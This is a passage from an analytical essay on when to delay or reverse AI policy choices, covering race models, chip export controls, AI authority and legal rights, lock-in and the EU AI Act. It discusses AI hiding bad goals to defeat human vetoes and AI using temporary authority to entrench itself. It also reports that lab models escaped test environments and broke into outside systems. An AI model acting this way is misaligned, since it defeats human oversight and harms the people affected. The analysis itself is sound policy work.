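The catastrophe does affect the choice if each state thinks its own chance of success differs from its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. The advantage of going first rises from 40 to 60, and it keeps rising as D increases. An accident that convinces both states that the danger is greater than they thought could therefore speed up the race. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back, though leaders of AI companies more often argue that they are the more careful ones.

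All this depends on the follower's payoff, which Tan calculates by assuming that the rival deploys an equally unsafe system now. In the waiting rule, this sets s at 1, which makes the right-hand side zero however large L is. If the rival would also hold back, the alternative to −60 is 0, and neither state should deploy. Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration for granted. The model borrows its setting from real option theory, but Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves it to later research to value the option to wait. The model explains why a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy would go first, but it doesn't establish how sure either state should be.

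### Changing the payoffs

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan shows that a liability of 2D, or 400 in the example, would make each state as cautious as a planner acting for both. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum can still help. At V = 100, a liability of 80 is enough to remove the advantage of going first. The state would have to deposit the money in advance, because no court would be left to collect it after an extinction, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. (In Tan's formula, the state owes the liability only if the AI fails. Tan's text instead proposes that the state forfeit the deposit whether or not the AI fails, in which case 40 is enough.) Tan supposes that a regulator could demand such deposits. A government could demand them from its own companies,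 but it is hard to see who would collect them from the American and Chinese governments.

The states could also agree to share the prize. If each would get half whoever won, neither would have any reason to accept the disadvantages of going first. At V = 100, the loser's share has to be at least 40 percent, and about 48 percent would make the states as cautious as the planner. But the winner would have to keep the promise after winning, and if victory brings the total dominance that Tan assumes, the loser could not enforce it.

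Verification affects s. If inspectors can show that the rival will be unable to deploy for years, the leading state can return to weighing the gains of deployment against its dangers. Tan warns that information about a rival's progress could be destabilising near the end of the race, because a state that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system at once. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize. The AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement relies on similar monitoring but would also keep both countries below the point where a last sprint could begin.

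### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, shows that the race fits this description only if the prize is large compared with the danger (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025).

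In the model, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. The first to succeed gets a prize worth A and the second gets one worth B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both countries suffer a harm H if either accelerates. When its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than H, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

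With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the expected prize rises by 24. The table shows what one country can expect for H below 24 and for H above 24.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| H = 15: baseline | 60 | 21 |
| H = 15: accelerate | 69 | 45 |
| H = 40: baseline | 60 | −4 |
| H = 40: accelerate | 44 | 20 |

If H is 15, accelerating is better in both columns. If H is 40, the game becomes what game theorists call a coordination game: each country should do whatever the other does, and both are much better off if both choose the baseline. The size of H affects the decision only in the left-hand column, where the rival is holding back. In the right-hand column the harm comes either way, so H cancels out, which is the same cancellation that Tan found.

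Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until somebody develops AGI. When H is 15, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 9 more than restraint once AGI arrives. If the chance of that is 10 percent a round, restraint lasts as long as it earns a country at least 1 more per round in the meantime than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn at least 9 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Slower development also probably would not earn more in the meantime, since customers usually want the better model. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other does, because long-term restraint then mainly requires that both earn more by going slowly together than by racing.

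Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

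According to an argument published in August 2026, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose winning has value W, ruin does harm D, and a launch brings ruin with probability p. If the rival holds back, launching alone is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is more than pD, or equivalently if p is below W / (W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if nobody launches. If p is above the threshold, two countries that could check on each other would both have reason to keep an agreement not to build.

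The ratio of D to W is less certain than this suggests. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning as much as he fears ruin, which would put the threshold at 50 percent.

Competition among companies can be dangerous even without a rival country. Economists at the University of Chicago have modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In a more fragmented industry with the same total resources, firms put more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers can make people better off in some versions of the model, but two countries don't have that option.

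These accounts differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens if one player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway. In the RAND report, one of the two countries always develops AGI, but it is safer if both go slowly. In the August argument, it is possible that nobody builds it. Under that last assumption, two states in Tan's suicide region that trusted each other to wait would both wait, because deploying alone has a negative expected value everywhere in the region. The models therefore have similar implications for a government that is certain its rival will go ahead, and the dispute is over whether it should be certain. Better evidence about the rival's plans could change the decision even if nobody learned more about how bad a catastrophe would be.

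### Selling advanced chips to China

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, so American chip exports affect how soon China could deploy it ahead of the United States. The United States cannot take back a chip after it reaches a Chinese data centre, though the chip becomes much less important over several years as better ones appear. Renting out chips over the internet is easier to reverse because the operator can cut off a customer, but the operator cannot recall models the customer has already trained.

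American rules now restrict both chip sales to China and Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The government considers sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a generation behind its Blackwell chips, case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), although Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be diverted from there. Shipments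 to many American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

Treating rented chips much like sold ones makes sense if the main danger is what Chinese companies could train over the next year. It makes less sense if the US government mostly fears chips that China would still have in a later crisis, because the government could end the rentals then.

Congress was considering stricter limits. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. The final text was due within days. The bills were likely to pass, but this was not certain because the White House had opposed them, as Semafor reported in August.

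The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where exported chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, so a ban without tracking would prevent only part of the harm. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips and require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. Unlike chips, these machines need servicing from their seller, which gives governments some control after the sale.

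The 18-month ban is a wait in the 1974 sense, and the House version of the bill also provides for learning during it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of that version, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the government would study how chip exports change the military, intelligence and cyber capabilities of countries such as China, and would produce an intelligence assessment of China's own chip production. Officials could change the technical limits 18 months after the resulting strategy.

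A ban in a statute is harder to lift early than an agency's rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Loosening a rule can't be fully undone, because chips exported while it is loose stay in China after it tightens.

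The main argument against refusing to sell American chips to China is that refusal may also be irreversible. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, Chinese chipmakers will improve as they produce more, and the customers may never come back. This is a forecast, and the MATCH Act is partly a response to it, since Chinese chip factories would find it harder to expand without foreign machines.

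Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 months without sales costs the United States $20 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance that the studies will show the sales to be too dangerous. If no Chinese maker could catch up in that time, waiting would pay if the avoidable loss exceeded $100 billion. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a Chinese maker catches up during the ban, costing the United States a further $30 billion in future sales. The avoidable loss would then have to exceed about $163 billion, or $350 billion if the chance of a Chinese maker catching up were 50 percent.

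The $30 billion counts against the ban only if selling would have kept those customers. If China means to replace American chips whatever the United States does, K is zero, and with a 20 percent chance of catching up, the figure falls from $163 billion to $125 billion. The planned assessment of Chinese production could help determine s. It is harder to find out whether American sales would slow that production, because the answer depends on what Beijing would do if the chips were for sale.

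## Giving AI systems legal rights or final authority

A government that gives an AI system final authority over some kind of decision, or legal rights that courts would enforce against the government, might lose the power to change course at all. By contrast, a government that regrets selling chips to a rival cannot get them back but can refuse further sales. In November 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give AI systems such authority or rights.

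### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that a view common inside Anthropic favours giving superintelligent AI some decision-making power. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think humanity will hand over authority safely, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the argument for self-driving cars, that once statistics show software drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

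Mills contrasted these views with statements by executives at two rival companies, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". His post, described in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), came after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than them, and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people should have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

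Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. He too considers handing over governance "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thinks automating tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug could save many lives, but that companies may need to slow some deployments to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds the next AI by itself. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

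Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

Some of the people building AI expect humans to hand control over to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one, from a large AI company, who thinks a benevolent AI will end up ruling humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but thinks it better than extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people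 share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

Amodei's distinction matters because tasks given to AI systems are usually easier to take back than legal rights or final authority. A city can order self-driving cars off its roads within a day if enough people still know how to drive. But steps that are easy to undo individually may be hard to undo together, as when every hospital relies on diagnostic software.

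### How people could lose the power to change course

Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place, so people cannot change it later even if they want to. It has been rare because rulers die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove these causes of change.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises an argument for how AI could make a constitution permanent. A country or alliance that dominated the world could train an AI to understand its constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It could then build police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AI when the meaning is unclear. It could keep copies of the AI in many places so that no attack could destroy them all, and regularly reload the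 original to check whether the enforcing systems had drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Leaders would not need all of this at the start. They might be secure for only ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power declines. If each period is twice as long as the one before and the regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

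Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of that argument and calls his own main account of it "pretty hand-wavy". One gap in that account is that someone would first have to give an AI a goal that it reliably keeps, which developers cannot yet do. If they never learn how, an AI could still take permanent control, but it would enforce something nobody had chosen.

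The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the idea of value lock-in mixes two processes. A stable power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition might continue until the values that compete best become the most common. Refusing to give an AI authority could help prevent a takeover but would do little about the effects of competition.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how humans could gradually lose influence without a takeover or any single decision to hand over power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. People would also find it harder to resist,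 because a strike doesn't work if nobody needs the strikers' labour. An organisation that kept people in charge for their own sake might lose out to competitors that did not.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Another objection is that people could live on what they own, as pensioners already do even though they could not defend their savings by force. But pensioners rely on courts and police to protect their savings, and the same process could weaken people's control over those institutions.

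*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the gradual route is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. They could do so only while those losing influence still have enough of it to act, so early signs are valuable. For example, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of American federal revenue in 2024. If that share fell steeply while AI companies paid more, the government would be becoming less dependent on its citizens' work.

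According to the same essay, a handover might not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to give control to an AI with good goals could be a grave mistake. But people can let an AI make nearly every decision and still keep a veto. Giving the AI final authority is better only when people would use the veto wrongly.

Suppose people can veto an AI's decisions. If the AI has good goals, it would produce 100 units of value, but mistaken vetoes would waste 10 of them. If it has bad goals, it would do 1,000 units of damage unless people stopped it. If the veto works, it is worth keeping whenever the chance of bad goals is above about 1 percent. The veto would not work if the AI hid its goals until it was too late, or if society could no longer manage without the AI.

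### Which early choices would last

MacAskill thinks people can reliably affect the distant future in ways other than preventing extinction. Some philosophers disagree, because most of what people do today will make no difference in a million years. He looks for events that could easily go differently, would have effects lasting about as long as those of extinction, and would predictably make the future better or worse. He expects such events to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

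Institutions enforced by AI could be hard to reverse. Leaders who never aged could keep their values in power, and people who designed new AI systems could choose those systems' goals. If settlers could defend a star system much more easily than others could attack it, the first division of space might last indefinitely.

It is harder to show that the effects would be predictably good or bad. Immortal leaders would clearly shape the future, but not necessarily for the worse. MacAskill argues more specifically that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that nobody could make them listen to opposing views.

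Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, but later generations could at least change some of what followed. Lock-in would end that ability, even if a sceptic is right to doubt that people have ever controlled their future.

### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued. Companies are legal persons but cannot vote, so a legislature could give AI systems some legal powers without others.

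In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because this status might let manufacturers escape responsibility. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law bars anyone from granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or astronomical objects. These lists suggest that legislators were also thinking about rivers and lakes. Campaigners had proposed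 legal rights for Utah's Great Salt Lake.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, prevent them from owning property or managing companies, bar anyone from marrying one, and hold people responsible for the harm their systems do. Holding people responsible makes sense whether or not AI can feel anything, but the declaration of nonsentience is a factual claim that would remain law even if scientists found evidence against it.

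These bans are legally easy to undo, because a later legislature can repeal them with an ordinary majority. Companies that by then owned very valuable AI systems would probably be the harder obstacle, because they would demand compensation for any loss of control over them.

Granting AI systems legal rights would be harder to undo than withholding them. The U.S. Constitution protects the property of any "person", and courts have long applied that protection to companies. If courts extended it to AI systems, a state that later withdrew personhood might have to pay for whatever property the systems had acquired. AI systems could also spend their money on lawyers and lobbyists to oppose repeal. Voting rights would be even riskier, because anyone with enough computers could copy an AI voter a million times.

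American states faced a version of this problem two centuries ago. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the college's charter, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it later. States then routinely did so, which made later charters easier to revise.

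### If some AI systems can suffer

If some AI systems can suffer, nobody can undo what they go through while legislators delay granting them rights. If none can, granting rights may bind people to burdensome duties that benefit no one. As with genetically modified sugar beet, both mistakes cause losses that nobody can recover.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, worries more about granting rights to systems that feel nothing. In an August 2025 essay, he wrote that there was no evidence that current models were conscious, and called work on their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He expects many people to believe that AI is conscious when it only seems to be, and to campaign for its rights and even its citizenship. He wants companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious. Constantin reports that Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans about human control. Their companies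 differ on AI welfare, however.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and has taken some inexpensive precautions. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible. If Anthropic later learns that it wronged a model by switching it off, it can run the model again, though this would not undo any past suffering.

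How long a government should wait before granting AI systems rights depends on how likely research is to show whether they can suffer. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that some systems can suffer. If they can, each year without rights does 20 units of harm, so the expected harm from a year's delay, c, is 0.6 × 20 = 12. If they can't, a permanent grant of rights would do people 100 units of harm in all, which is L. If a year's research has a 50 percent chance of giving the answer, the chance that it shows the grant would be a mistake, q, is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Then q × L is 20, which is more than 12, so the government should wait. If the research has only a 10 percent chance of giving the answer, q × L falls to 4 and the government should grant rights now.

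Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so the lower chance is probably more realistic. Someone who thinks suffering is very unlikely doesn't need this calculation, because a permanent grant of rights already looks wrong given what we know now. But even then c is above zero, and it grows with the number of systems running. Precautions that take few resources and that people can withdraw are therefore easier to justify than either full rights or no protections.

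### Whether later people would choose well

A common argument for postponing decisions about giving AI systems legal rights or final authority is that later generations will know more. This argument assumes that later generations will want the same things as the present one and will still be able to choose.

If the probability that the people in charge later will be able and willing to use the news well is u, the expected gain from waiting is q × u × L. In the dam example, with c = 5, q = 0.3 and L = 20, waiting is worthwhile only if u is above five in six. If later planners might use their freedom to do something worse than building the dam, even a u above five in six does not guarantee that waiting is worthwhile.

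Legislators have used the options left open to them both well and badly. The American Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and prevented anyone from amending that clause earlier. In 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed, though slavery itself continued until 1865. In 1933 the German parliament, under threat and with many of its members under arrest or in hiding, used its power to amend the constitution to let Hitler's government make laws alone. West Germany's 1949 constitution put democracy and human dignity beyond amendment, taking one choice away from later voters to protect their power to make others.

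People who fear what their successors will do have a reason to entrench their own values. MacAskill notes that leaving the future open can seem reckless if fascists might take over later. But fascists could use the same argument to entrench fascism, so we can't use it to decide whose values deserve protection.

AI could leave future decision-makers better informed but with worse judgment. MacAskill discusses the idea, often credited to Max Planck, that science advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work in a similar way. If people choose the values of the AI systems that succeed them, or learn to fix their own beliefs permanently, newcomers may stop bringing new ideas. A population designed to approve of its rulers would not want to replace them, even if it could. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, later people may see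 clearly what has gone wrong but no longer have the influence to correct it.

This weakens the case for waiting passively. It favours using some of the delay to keep elections, open debate and independent courts working, so that u stays high. It does not favour a permanent grant today, which would also leave later people unable to correct a mistake.

### Grants that people can take back

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits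 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

A legislature could treat authority in the same way by letting an AI system set hospital schedules or decide small insurance claims for five years, with a sunset clause to end the arrangement unless legislators renewed it. The main danger is that the system could use its temporary authority to gain more, as leaders in MacAskill's example use ten secure years to obtain twenty more. It should therefore have no control over its own renewal. It should not count votes, command the police or write the only assessment of its performance. The hospital would also need enough staff who could do the work if the arrangement ended. Otherwise legislators would have to renew it, however badly the system had performed.

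Countries could also give AI systems authority temporarily. MacAskill suggests that two powers might sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it, after each checks that the other's military AI would obey it. This could spare both the harm of a conflict. An end date would reduce the risk of binding their successors to a bad treaty, provided the AI systems stopped enforcing it on that date.

Legislators who grant AI systems legal rights could reserve the power to amend or withdraw them, as US states did with corporate charters after the *Dartmouth* ruling. They would have to state in advance what would happen to an AI system's property and contracts if it lost its legal status, because other people would by then rely on them. A protection against cruelty would be easier to withdraw than a right to own property, because it would not let AI systems build up wealth.

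Making AI systems' rights revocable, however, could weaken one reason for granting them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. That could reduce the danger from AI with the wrong goals, whether or not it can suffer. But the incentive works only if the AI expects people to keep their agreements, and it has less reason to expect this if people can cancel its rights at will. A legislature could meet part of this objection by guaranteeing the rights for a fixed term and limiting how much property an AI system could hold during that term.

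## The European Union's AI Act, a broad law passed early

A law that limits AI can itself be hard to undo. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) compares passing a law to making an investment. Lawmakers can't recover what they spent if the rule proves useless, they don't know in advance how useful it will be, and they can usually pass it later. With a law such as the European Union's AI Act, companies' spending on compliance is the larger sunk cost. But passing a law also lets lawmakers learn from how it works in practice.

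In the Harvard Kennedy School paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. These options have value only if someone monitors the law's effects and legislators are willing to reopen it. The paper also advises erring on the side of caution, because AI might do near-existential harm.

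How well these two pieces of advice fit together depends on how easily lawmakers can correct a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year without a law does 10 units of harm. There is a 40 percent chance that a year's wait would show the planned law to be badly aimed, and a badly aimed law would do 60 units of lasting harm. If nobody could change the law, the expected loss from passing it now, q × L, would be 24 units, more than the 10 from waiting, so lawmakers should wait. If they could correct it at a total loss of 15 units, including what companies had wasted on complying, the expected loss would fall to 6 units and they should pass it now.

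### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by how people use them. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Companies that supply AI for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and synthetic images face lighter transparency rules, and most other uses face none.

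A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document them and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect at different times. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission could not investigate or fine the developers of these models for the first year of those duties, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide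 turnover.

### What the first draft missed

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified a system mainly by its intended purpose. This approach works for software built to sort CVs, but not for a model that can also write malware and tutor a child. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators agreed on the final text a year later.

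The delay let the negotiators take account of news about AI, though they had not been waiting for it. If the proposal had become law within a year, the Commission would have had few powers over the developers it is now questioning.

The final text may have a similar gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Rules that applied to companies instead of models could more easily cover what happens inside a laboratory, but switching to them would require new legislation.

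### What officials can change without a new law

| What changes | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts draft it and the Commission judges whether it is adequate | About ten months for the first version |
| The list of high-risk uses, the computing threshold and the documents developers must keep | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three months for objections, or six if extended |
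| Definitions, bans, most duties and start dates | The Parliament and the Council | Eight months for the 2026 amendments |

The code of practice is easy to revise partly because nobody has to sign it. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but they may do so in other ways.

The Commission changes the high-risk list through delegated acts, detailed rules it may adopt without a full legislative procedure. It can add a use that is as dangerous as those already listed, but it can remove one only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. In Gibson and Tang's terms, expanding the list is easier than abandoning part of it. This is sensible if the main fear is lasting harm, but a useless rule could survive because nobody can prove it does nothing.

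### The Digital Omnibus as a test of reversibility

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Companies can most easily show compliance by following harmonised standards, and the Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write these by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August. Several governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules.

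The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional deal the following May, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

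The Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal, available on IPEX, a site where parliaments exchange EU documents, would have linked the start to the availability of standards, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

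The amendments went beyond dates:

- They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance generally no longer counts.
- They moved machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into a separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
- They softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it.
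- They banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

Lawmakers therefore changed a core definition, a duty and the Act's scope as quickly as they changed the dates. A statute can be fairly easy to amend when most governments want the same thing and face a deadline. The Omnibus is weaker evidence that bigger changes would be easy, because it left the risk classes and the duties for general-purpose models in place. Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gained time.

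### Whether the postponement was worthwhile

Nobody knows exactly how much harm the high-risk rules would have prevented in those 16 months. One method Gibson and Tang discuss is break-even analysis, which Wesseler and his colleagues used for sugar beet. Suppose making a system comply costs €30,000, and half of the companies that did so before the standards were ready would have to redo the work. Postponement then saves an average of €15,000 per system, and is worthwhile if the harm it allows per system is smaller than that. The harm may be smaller for a tool that ranks applicants for a small firm, but a tool that screens hundreds of thousands of applicants could do more than €15,000 of harm by unfairly rejecting a few of them.

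The harm may also continue after December 2027. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market on the start date unless its design changes significantly, and its maker may keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The postponement therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of new systems, some for many years, and gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. These effects count toward the cost of delay, c.

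### Who had already paid

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. This is a forecast and does not show how much companies had spent by July 2026.

Much of the money companies had spent was probably spent early rather than wasted. A company that prepared its CV-sorting tool for August 2026 will need most of the same documents in December 2027. If it spent €30,000, the delay cost it about €2,000 in interest at 5 percent a year, plus whatever it spends to keep the documents current. A manufacturer whose product no longer counts as high-risk may have lost almost everything it spent on the Act's requirements. The staff training requirement had applied for nearly 18 months before lawmakers softened it, so many companies had already paid for courses.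 Their employees presumably still benefit from that training.

Companies that had done nothing fared best. While the outcome was uncertain, Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* advised companies to keep plans for both deadlines, because the old deadline would apply if the amendments came late. Suppose a company that complies early wastes €15,000 if the rules change, while one that waits until the last minute pays an extra €5,000 if they don't. Waiting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a change is above 25 percent.

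After one postponement, many companies may see a real chance of another. Companies have less reason to prepare for a requirement they expect lawmakers to change, a drawback of flexibility that the waiting rule does not show directly. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by saying in advance what evidence would move a deadline, as the Commission tried to do by linking the dates to standards.

### How often lawmakers correct a law

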